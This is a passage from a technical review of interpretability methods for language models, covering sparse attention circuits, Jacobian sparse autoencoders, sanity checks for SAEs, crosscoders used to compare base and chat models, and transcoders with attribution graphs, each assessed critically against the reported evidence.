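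They then looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for the model's behaviour on a task. They ranked attention heads by how much the output changed when they replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. Then they froze all but the top-ranked heads and counted how many heads it took to reproduce 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, compared with 61 for the original. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

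Much of the reduction in edges follows from the penalty. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a prompt of 20 tokens has 30,240 possible edges, of which only about 67 would be open at the average rate. No circuit in the sparse model could be much larger than that. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the penalty counts edges and could have left a few open in every head. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful circuit should be both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. The 90% criterion tests only whether the circuit is sufficient.

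The sparse model also makes it easier to trace how one internal feature affects another. Draye and colleagues traced these effects by training cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that use sparse latents to reproduce the outputs of the model's non-attention layers. Explaining 90% of the influence between two of these latents took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse GPT-2. Closed gates have exactly zero influence in this analysis, which saves hours of computation per prompt. But the analysis holds the attention weights fixed when computing derivatives, so it can't detect the leak through the softmax denominator.

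### Whether the circuits belong to the original model

Draye and colleagues found that the sparse GPT-2 and the original shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads on two tasks. The overlap was much smaller for individual edges. Only 5% to 10% of each sparse head's edges were among the strongest edges of the same head in the original, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. In later layers, the original directs much of its attention to the first token of the text, while the sparse model almost stops doing so from the sixth layer on.

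They conclude that the training reorganises the computation rather than merely removing weak edges, and they say they never aimed to preserve the original circuit. The circuits therefore belong to a new model and are only indirect evidence about the original, like the zeros in Kulick and colleagues' pruned language model.

It also limits what can be concluded from the 0.22%. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in transformer attention is redundant, and Barez and colleagues suggest that many attention patterns may be noise. The experiment shows that a model of GPT-2's size can predict short texts almost as well with very few attention edges. But GPT-2 could have learned a different way to do this during the sparse training, when it processed at least 20 billion tokens, judging by the batch size and number of steps.

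One could test whether the edges were redundant in the original model by closing the same gates in it, without further training, and measuring how much the loss rises. The low overlap suggests that it would rise a lot. Another useful comparison would be a copy of GPT-2 trained on the same text for the same number of steps without the penalty. If its important heads also overlapped with the original's by only 40% to 50%, much of the reorganisation would be due to the extra training.

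## Penalising sensitivities between sparse autoencoder latents

Draye and colleagues reduced the number of attention edges by retraining the language model. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and look for latents with few edges between them. They train two sparse autoencoders, one before and one after a layer, and put an L1 penalty on the Jacobian between their latents.

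### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, a layer of a language model produces a vector of activations with hundreds or thousands of entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, with each concept as a direction and only a few concepts present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to find these directions. Its encoder computes latents s from an activation vector x, and its decoder computes a reconstruction x̂ from the latents:

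s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here φ is ReLU or a similar function. Each latent has a column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. There are many more latents than entries in x. For Pythia-70m, a small open language model whose activations have 512 entries, Farnik and colleagues used 32,768 latents in some runs.

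With so many latents, there are countless ways to reconstruct x. Training therefore minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping most latents at zero. It can enforce this sparsity with an L1 penalty on the latents or with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. Unlike the top-k rule, the L1 penalty also shrinks the active latents.

The L1 version has the rescaling loophole, because shrinking a latent and lengthening its decoder direction to match lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual fix is to keep every decoder direction at length 1.

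### Why the links stay dense

Each transformer block contains attention and an MLP, a feedforward network that processes each token separately. Suppose one SAE encodes an MLP's inputs and another encodes its outputs. Both have few active latents, but every active output latent may still depend on every active input latent.

As in the earlier rotation examples, the number of links depends on the choice of latents. The same layer can have four links with one pair of output latents and two with another. An ordinary SAE learns output latents that reconstruct the outputs sparsely, but its training doesn't reward having fewer links. Adding an L1 penalty on the derivatives provides that reward.

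### Making the penalty affordable

Farnik and colleagues train both SAEs together with a top-k rule and minimise

error in x + error in y + (λ/k²)·Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

where x is the MLP's input, y is its output, and Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j. With 32,000 latents on each side, J has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens.

However, at most k² entries can be non-zero on any one token. Only k output latents are active, and a small change in the input leaves the others at zero, so at most k rows of J have non-zero entries. For the columns, the decoder is linear, so slightly raising an inactive input latent would normally change x̂. To prevent this, Farnik and colleagues apply the top-k rule again before decoding. With k = 2 and latents (5, 3, 0, 0), the rule changes nothing, because only two latents are non-zero. If the third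 latent rises to 0.01, the rule sets it back to zero and x̂ stays the same. The derivative with respect to every inactive input latent is therefore zero, so at most k columns have non-zero entries.

Farnik and colleagues use k = 32, so J has at most 1,024 non-zero entries per token, about a millionth of the full table. The chain rule gives them as

J = E W₂ D W₁ C

C holds the decoder directions of the active input latents, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of its activation function, and E holds the encoder weights of the active output latents. Computing the Jacobian this way takes three matrix multiplications and a few fast operations, whereas automatic differentiation would need k backward passes. On Pythia-70m, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train and a single ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty added about six minutes to the time needed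 to train two ordinary SAEs.

Rescaling the latents of either SAE could also shrink these derivatives without removing a link. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by resetting every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

This description of the layer is incomplete because J covers only what the MLP does with the reconstruction x̂. Any part of x that the input SAE fails to reconstruct can affect the real output without appearing as a link.

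### Sparsity and reconstruction

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The penalty doesn't make derivatives between active latents exactly zero, so they counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. Over 10 million tokens, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large derivatives than ordinary ones. A penalty that scaled all derivatives down equally would also lower this count. To check whether this explained the result, they compared different norms of the Jacobian and found that those dominated by its largest entries fell much less than the L1 norm. The Jacobian had become slightly smaller overall, but most of the effect was due to sparsity.

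Small values of λ hardly affect the reconstructions, and values above 1 make them clearly worse. Farnik and colleagues chose 0.5 for the largest model and 1 for the smaller ones. To measure the effect on the language model's predictions, they replaced its activations with the reconstructions and recorded how much its prediction loss rose, relative to the rise when they replaced the activations with zeros. At the chosen values of λ, this relative rise was only slightly larger than for ordinary SAEs.

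This comparison probably understates the damage, because it averages the scores of the two SAEs, and almost all of the deterioration is in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not determine the cause. One possibility is that some output latents get into the top k because of a large encoder bias and hardly depend on the input. Their derivatives would be close to zero, but they would carry little information, and this would hurt only the output SAE. Counting the output latents that are active on nearly every token would test this.

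Some of the strongest links are easy to interpret. One in Pythia-410m connects two latents that are both active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". Its derivative is about 0.4, and the input latent reaches about 20 in many examples, enough to account for the output latent's value of about 7. The layer seems to pass this concept on rather than compute a new one. But a link with a large derivative may contribute little on a particular text. Another pair, with a derivative of about 0.33, responds to "there" in phrases such as "there is". In one example, the input latent never exceeds 0.57, so it adds at most 0.19 to an output latent that reaches 4.7.

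Like SPARTAN's graphs, these links are local, since two latents are linked only at tokens where both are active. In a sample of 10,000 web documents, the median pair of latents in Pythia-410m was active together on only six tokens. Any summary of the links over a whole dataset therefore uses very few examples for most pairs.

### Large changes and inactive latents

Farnik and colleagues tested whether the derivatives also predict the effect of larger changes by lowering active input latents by 1 (the median active value is 2.5) and comparing the change in an output latent with the derivative. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs from Pythia-410m, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly. In a smaller sample from Pythia-70m, 88% of the relationships were straight lines, 10% were straight lines with a jump to zero, and 2% were neither.

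In most of the failures, the derivative is near zero but the output latent changes a lot. Typically, the input latent was just above a value at which the output latent jumps, so lowering it switched the output latent off. The top-k rule can cause such jumps, since an output latent drops to zero as soon as 32 others exceed it.

The 97.7% figure offers limited reassurance because it could come mostly from pairs with no real link, where the derivative and the change are both close to zero and so agree trivially. The remaining 2.3% is about 24 pairs per token. A Jacobian SAE is supposed to have few large derivatives, so these 24 could be a considerable share of the real links. The number of large changes that had a derivative near zero would be more informative.

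The test also covers only latents that are already active. If an input latent pushes an output latent out of the top k, the output latent is inactive and the derivative is zero, even though removing the input latent would activate it. The method therefore can't show when one concept completely suppresses another.

### A transformer with random weights

Some of the structure in text survives in the activations of an untrained network, where an SAE can find it and produce latents that look meaningful. Heap and others found in 2025 that ordinary SAEs get roughly the same interpretability scores on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one, so these scores aren't evidence about what the trained model learned.

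Farnik and colleagues ran the same control for links by training both kinds of SAE on the transformer after giving it new random weights. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained model than in the random one, and the penalty also increased sparsity by a larger factor in the trained model. This is good evidence that the sparsity reflects something the model learned, because a penalty that forced sparsity on any network would have worked about equally well on both models.

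Counting derivatives above fixed thresholds weakens the comparison, because random weights may produce derivatives of a different overall size. Rescaling every Jacobian to the same norm before counting would remove this doubt. Even then, the comparison would show only that the sparsity depends on the learned weights, not whether a particular link or the latents it connects are the right ones.

### SAEs with random directions

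Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the latents themselves, starting with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs on these vectors with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active for each vector. They compared the plain top-k rule with BatchTopK, which picks the largest latents across a whole batch; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which arranges the latents in a hierarchy.

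When all directions were equally common, the plain top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200. The top-k result shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other SAEs failed because of their design or training.

In a second test, some directions were thousands of times more common than others, as is typical of real concepts. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the plain top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, so explained variance doesn't show how many directions an SAE has found. The low recovery rates matter less here than in the first test, because the SAEs mostly found the common directions. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the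 most common 7% to 9% of directions account for 50% to 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%.

In real language models, the true directions are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs whose weights could not move freely from their random starting values, and ran the same tests on them as on ordinary SAEs. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

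| Version | Explained variance | Concept prediction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder stays near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept prediction measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. In a separate interpretability test, the SAE whose decoder stayed near random directions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

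Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. That is too strong, for several reasons:

- They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each test. No single baseline in the table matches it on all of them.
- Across three layers from two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on concept prediction and editing. With three runs per version, the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence of equality.
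- The editing score is the average of two parts, the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts. An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5. On the Llama model, a failed SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. Measured from 0.5, the SAE with a fixed decoder in the table gains 0.05, whereas the trained one gains 0.22.
- A decoder that stays "near" random directions can still learn a lot. The rule requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

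The results on concept prediction and interpretability are still a serious problem for treating such scores as proof. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

This matters for Jacobian SAEs because part of the case for them is that their latents get the same interpretability scores as ordinary ones. They use the plain top-k rule, which was the best design on artificial data, but on real activations the restricted versions of top-k SAEs were about as competitive as those of the other designs. A useful further control would be to fix both decoders at random directions, train the encoders with the Jacobian penalty, and count the large derivatives. If the count were nearly as low as with learned directions, the sparse links would be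 little evidence that the latents are the right ones.

### Links between concepts at different tokens

Jacobian SAEs link latents at the same token. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, also look for links from earlier tokens to later ones. They describe the activations of one layer as x(t) = A z(t), where t is the position of the token, and the latents as

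z(t) = B₁z(t−1) + … + B_L z(t−L) + M z(t) + noise

This is the linear forecasting model from the section on Granger causality, applied to latents and extended with a matrix M for links within a token. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the size of the noise, and an L1 penalty on the entries of M and all the B matrices. Because the model is linear, these entries are the derivatives between latents, so training doesn't need to compute a Jacobian. IDOL, the nonlinear method that penalises the Jacobian of a latent transition, ran out of memory above 200 latents. The linear method handled 1,024 latents on simulated data, and its latents had a mean correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones.

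The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. An early version of the paper relied on IDOL's theorem, but in the conference version Song and colleagues say it doesn't directly apply, because a linear process can't meet the theorem's variability condition. Their new theorem allows the learned latents to be arbitrary invertible mixtures of the true ones unless M has a special structure. One sufficient structure is that every latent that affects others within a token affects at least one that no other latent affects. The theorem also requires that the latents not outnumber the entries in the activation vector, so it doesn't cover the main examples, which use 3,072 latents for Pythia-160m's 768-entry activation vectors.

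Many of the links make sense. In legal texts, a latent for "appeals" leads to one for "affirmed", as when a higher court confirms a decision. Nationality adjectives lead to nouns that often follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. Within a token, a latent for months links to one for full dates, though with a coefficient of only 0.02.

Song and colleagues tested whether the method recovers known patterns in legal, XML and email texts with obvious sequences. They calculated a score by dividing the coefficient of the strongest relevant link by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. Their method scored 19.95, 8.63 and 2.66, compared with 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74 for an ordinary SAE followed by a regression. But the L1 penalty raises this score by itself, because it pushes the other coefficients towards zero. A coefficient of 1 among 99 zeros scores about 10, while the same coefficient among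 99 values of 0.5 and −0.5 scores about 2. Adding an L1 penalty to the baseline's regression would make the comparison fairer.

None of this shows that the language model uses the links. The links between tokens can't be direct dependencies in the model's computation, although Song and colleagues call them causal. On a fixed text, a transformer layer's activations at one token depend on lower layers at that token and earlier ones, not on the same layer's activations at earlier tokens. Changing the "appeals" latent would therefore leave the "affirmed" latent in that layer unchanged, however large the coefficient between them. The text and the lower layers influence both latents and can create a link between them, much as an unobserved series can create an edge between two others in a forecast.

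The links within a token have a similar problem. Both latents are computed from the same activation vector, so a link between them may only mean that the two concepts tend to occur together. Song and colleagues' steering experiments tested the concepts, not the links. An earlier concept can still influence higher layers at later tokens, or the words the model goes on to write. Testing for this influence would mean changing the "appeals" latent and checking whether "affirmed" becomes more or less likely in the model's output.

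## Crosscoders and differences created by the penalty

Each sparse autoencoder in the last section describes one layer of one model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with a single set of latents, so researchers can use it to look for what training has changed. They usually compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a chat model made by training the base model further on conversations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in a note they call preliminary, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) then found that the L1 penalty itself creates many of the apparent differences between the models.

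### Two decoder vectors per latent

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes an activation vector from the same layer of each. The encoder combines the two vectors into one set of latent values f₁, f₂, and so on. Each latent j has a base vector bⱼ and a chat vector cⱼ, and the decoder computes

reconstruction of the base activation = Σ fⱼbⱼ + constant

reconstruction of the chat activation = Σ fⱼcⱼ + constant

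Training minimises the reconstruction errors of both models plus the penalty

μ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

For given latent values, this is a group LASSO penalty in which every decoder vector is its own group, so training can remove a latent's base vector and keep its chat vector. Researchers then take the missing base vector as a sign that the base model doesn't use the latent. Multiplying by fⱼ also prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling, because halving a latent's value and doubling its vectors leaves the penalty unchanged.

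The penalty could instead treat the two vectors as one long vector with length √(‖b‖² + ‖c‖²). Under the sum of lengths, the penalty pulls the base vector b toward zero with the same strength whatever its length. Under the joint length, if ‖c‖ = 4 and ‖b‖ = 0.1, the pull is only 2.5% as strong, and it approaches zero as b shrinks. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because they wanted to find latents specific to one model, although the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the joint length doesn't produce exclusive latents at all. So whether a crosscoder shows a separate group of exclusive latents depends on the form of the penalty.

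Minder and colleagues use a score to compare the lengths. When the chat vector is longer, the score equals 1 − ‖b‖/(2‖c‖), which is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base vector is zero. They call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, so its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths fell into three clear clusters, with four to five thousand latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, which is a reason to doubt that they represent concepts the model learned or lost in fine-tuning.

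### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 1, in the same direction, to the base model's. One latent with value 1 represents the concept. The table compares three choices of vector lengths, using half the squared error and μ = 2.

| Base vector | Chat vector | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
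| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

The last row is the minimum. Removing the base vector lowers the penalty by 2 and raises the error by only 0.5, so the latent gets a score of 1 and looks chat-only, even though the base model contains the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The same shrinkage distorted input selection in forecasting networks, but here it creates an apparent difference between two models. Penalizing the joint length would have kept both vectors, at about 0.51 and 2.06, for a score of 0.875.

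### Latent decoupling

A shared concept can also look exclusive to one model when the crosscoder splits it between two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same vector of length 1. Out of 100 tokens, the concept is present in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 20. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. But two latents can reconstruct everything equally well, one with only a chat vector, active on 80 tokens, and one with only a base vector, also active on 80.

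| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, with μ = 1 | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Active latents, summed over tokens | 100 | 160 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, but the two-latent solution leaves one latent free to reduce the error elsewhere. When latents are scarce, the full training objective therefore favours the two-latent solution. This solution is wrong because its "chat-only" latent is active on 80 tokens, and the base model also has the concept it represents on 60 of them.

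Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only latent and one base-only latent, whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. Such a pair can reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept, but it isn't evidence of a new concept.

Decoupling may also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models they compared. They reproduced this with artificial data in which both models drew on the same concepts but often used them at different times. Concepts that the two models rarely used at the same time became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

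### Two ratios for each latent

To detect these failures, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a latent's chat vector is present in each model. For a chat vector c of length 1 and a target vector y(x) at each token x, the multiple of the latent's contribution that fits the target best is

β = Σ f(x)·(y(x)·c) / Σ f(x)²

They compute β once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the chat model, then divide the first by the second. Two kinds of target give two ratios:

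- The **error ratio** uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if the base model contains the concept but the crosscoder fails to reconstruct it, as in complete shrinkage.
- The **reconstruction ratio** uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation. It is high if other latents already supply the concept to the base model, as in decoupling.

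Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The concept with strengths 4 and 1 has a reconstruction ratio of 0 but fails because its error ratio is 1/4 = 0.25. The chat-only half of the split concept has an error ratio of 0 but fails because its reconstruction ratio is 60/80 = 0.75.

Both ratios measure only components along the chat vector c. If the base model represented the same concept with a vector at right angles to c, both ratios would be close to zero and the latent would pass. Passing is therefore evidence that the base model lacks this direction, which is a slightly weaker claim than that it lacks the concept.

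### BatchTopK and the surviving latents

The proposed remedy is to stop penalising lengths. BatchTopK takes a batch of n tokens, keeps the n·k largest values of f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖), and sets all other latent values to zero. It does not shorten the vectors of the latents it keeps. The concept with strengths 4 and 1 would get vectors of those lengths and a score of 0.875, so it would no longer count as chat-only. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept, because the two-latent solution uses 160 of the available places and the three-latent solution only 100.

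Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active per token. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In this table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6, a more lenient test than the earlier one.

| Models compared | Exclusive to tuned model, L1 | Of these, false | Exclusive to tuned model, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
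|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

For the Gemma chat model, 1,044 latents survive under L1 and 133 under BatchTopK, but the L1 survivors are mixed in with twice as many false ones. The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than Minder and colleagues suggest, because a method that labels nothing would also make no false attributions, even though it would find no differences.

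A stricter test gives a different result. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each Gemma crosscoder and counted those with both ratios below 0.2. They found 13 under L1 and 301 under BatchTopK. These counts may not be exact, because the same table lists 3,269 BatchTopK latents at a threshold of 0.8, which is more than the number compared. Only 134 BatchTopK latents score 0.9 or more, so at least 167 of the 301 score lower and would not count as chat-only. They may score lower because they have a sizeable base vector that points in a different direction.

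The problem with L1 also appears in another team's crosscoder. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had trained a smaller L1 crosscoder on the same Gemma models for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Minder and colleagues tested its 265 chat-only latents and found even higher error ratios than in their own crosscoder.

### Tests on chat behaviour

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the chat model's output. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own, which is zero if the two are identical. If a latent is decoupled, the base activation already contains the concept, so this procedure adds it a second time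 and should reduce the divergence only slightly.

Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The two crosscoders had almost identical figures, so they capture about the same amount of the difference between the models.

The two crosscoders differ in whether their vector lengths identify the important latents. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 highest-scoring latents of each crosscoder into two halves. Under BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the lower-scoring half by 6%. Under L1, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, and in some cases did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by the two ratios instead selected a half that did nearly as well as BatchTopK's higher-scoring half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found useful latents, but its vector lengths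 were a poor way to identify them.

This is good evidence for the BatchTopK ranking but less direct evidence for the chat-only label, because at most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the better half have that label. The encoder also reads the chat model's activations, so the experiment passes information from the chat model to the base model. It shows that the latents carry part of the difference, but not how the chat model computes it.

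Much of the difference is concentrated at a few positions. About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents are active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends. Replacing the base activation with the full chat activation at only those tokens worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the better half of the latents.

Steering experiments, in which researchers add a latent's vector to the activations and observe the output, give more specific evidence. One BatchTopK latent is active on requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues added its chat vector while the model read a question about how to make cheese, the model first refused, citing safety precautions, and then gave some general information. Steering with a latent for stereotyped questions made the model cite harmful stereotypes in its refusal instead, but this required five times the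 strength.

### What BatchTopK leaves open

BatchTopK removes the pressure on vector lengths, but it still assumes that few latents are active. The researchers choose the average number, and the models may use more concepts than that. Concepts that don't fit within the limit end up in the reconstruction error or share a latent with another concept. The error clearly matters. Over whole responses, giving the base model the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than giving it the chat model's reconstruction, although the reconstruction reduced it much more near the start of responses.

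Competition among latents to be active also favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents that were genuinely chat-specific.

This bias is a bigger problem when fine-tuning changes the model only a little, as the empty BatchTopK results for the reasoning and medical models suggest. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term for how well the latents predict the difference between the two models' activations, and excludes shared latents from that prediction. On ten models with deliberately trained behaviours, such as believing false facts, this method found latents that could strengthen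 or weaken the behaviour.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some latents for each model and fix the other model's vector at zero. In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder but usually gave more false positives. The researchers set the zeros before training, so the zeros alone are not evidence of anything. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false positives to avoid missing a real difference. That is reasonable if someone can check the candidates, but Anthropic warns that one comparison can produce thousands of unique latents.

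A correct label also doesn't guarantee a meaningful latent, as BatchTopK's poor results on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data suggest. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't tell a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. Kassem and colleagues' procedure checks for this by adding the latent's vector to the base model as well. If the base model then shows the behaviour, it already had the capability before fine-tuning.

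## Transcoders that reproduce outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder is meant to describe how a layer computes its output, whereas sparse autoencoders and crosscoders describe what a model's activations contain. It receives the same input as the layer and learns to predict the layer's output using latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then study the transcoder in place of the layer. But the transcoder may compute the output by a different mechanism than the layer does, even if its predictions are accurate.

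### From transcoders to attribution graphs

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on the MLPs of small language models. A transcoder has the same architecture as a ReLU sparse autoencoder, but its output ŷ is trained to match the MLP's output instead of the input x. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus an L1 penalty on the latents.

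This change makes the links between layers simpler. When sparse autoencoders sit on either side of an MLP, the derivatives between their latents change with the input, which is why Jacobian sparse autoencoders compute a new Jacobian at every token. With a transcoder in place of each MLP, an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later latent at the same token, before the later one's ReLU, is

value of the earlier latent × (its decoder vector · the later latent's encoder vector)

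If the two vectors are (1, 2) and (3, −1), their dot product is 1 on every input, so an earlier latent with a value of 4 contributes 4. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied encoder vectors by the vectors for single tokens. One latent in GPT-2 scored highest on pieces of mainly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski", so they could guess its meaning without reading any text.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to cross-layer transcoders. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. A cross-layer latent reads this stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP there and for every later MLP. The reconstruction of an MLP's output is the sum of what all latents at that layer and below write to it. The penalty on a latent with value a is

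λ·tanh(c·‖w‖·a)

where w is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, this is closer to counting active latents than L1 is.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on a test that excluded easy tokens by using only those the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and takes this to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason a certain circuit is missing from that model. The 98.7% was measured on the paper's own task prompts, so it isn't comparable with the 50%. Agreement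 on outputs also can't rule out a poor transcoder, because a transcoder can match the outputs and still leave out a step.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back in as constants and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, so the resulting model has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. They draw it as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the tokens, the active latents, the errors, and the scores of possible next tokens. The weight of an edge is the source's contribution to the target, including contributions that attention carries from one token to another. A graph can have millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes while lowering the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski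 and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for finding, drawing and checking such graphs.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues check it by changing latents in the original model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate.

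They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and measured the change in downstream latents. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

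These tests are weaker than they look, and Ameisen and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. With attention held fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is nearly certain to match the graph, because both are computed from the same decoder and encoder vectors. Only the indirect effects test the graph, and part of the 0.72 may come from direct ones. In the case studies, they usually changed groups of latents together and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) similarly found that ablating a single cross-layer latent in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B had no effect for most latents, which it attributes to redundancy.

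### A latent for one repeated point

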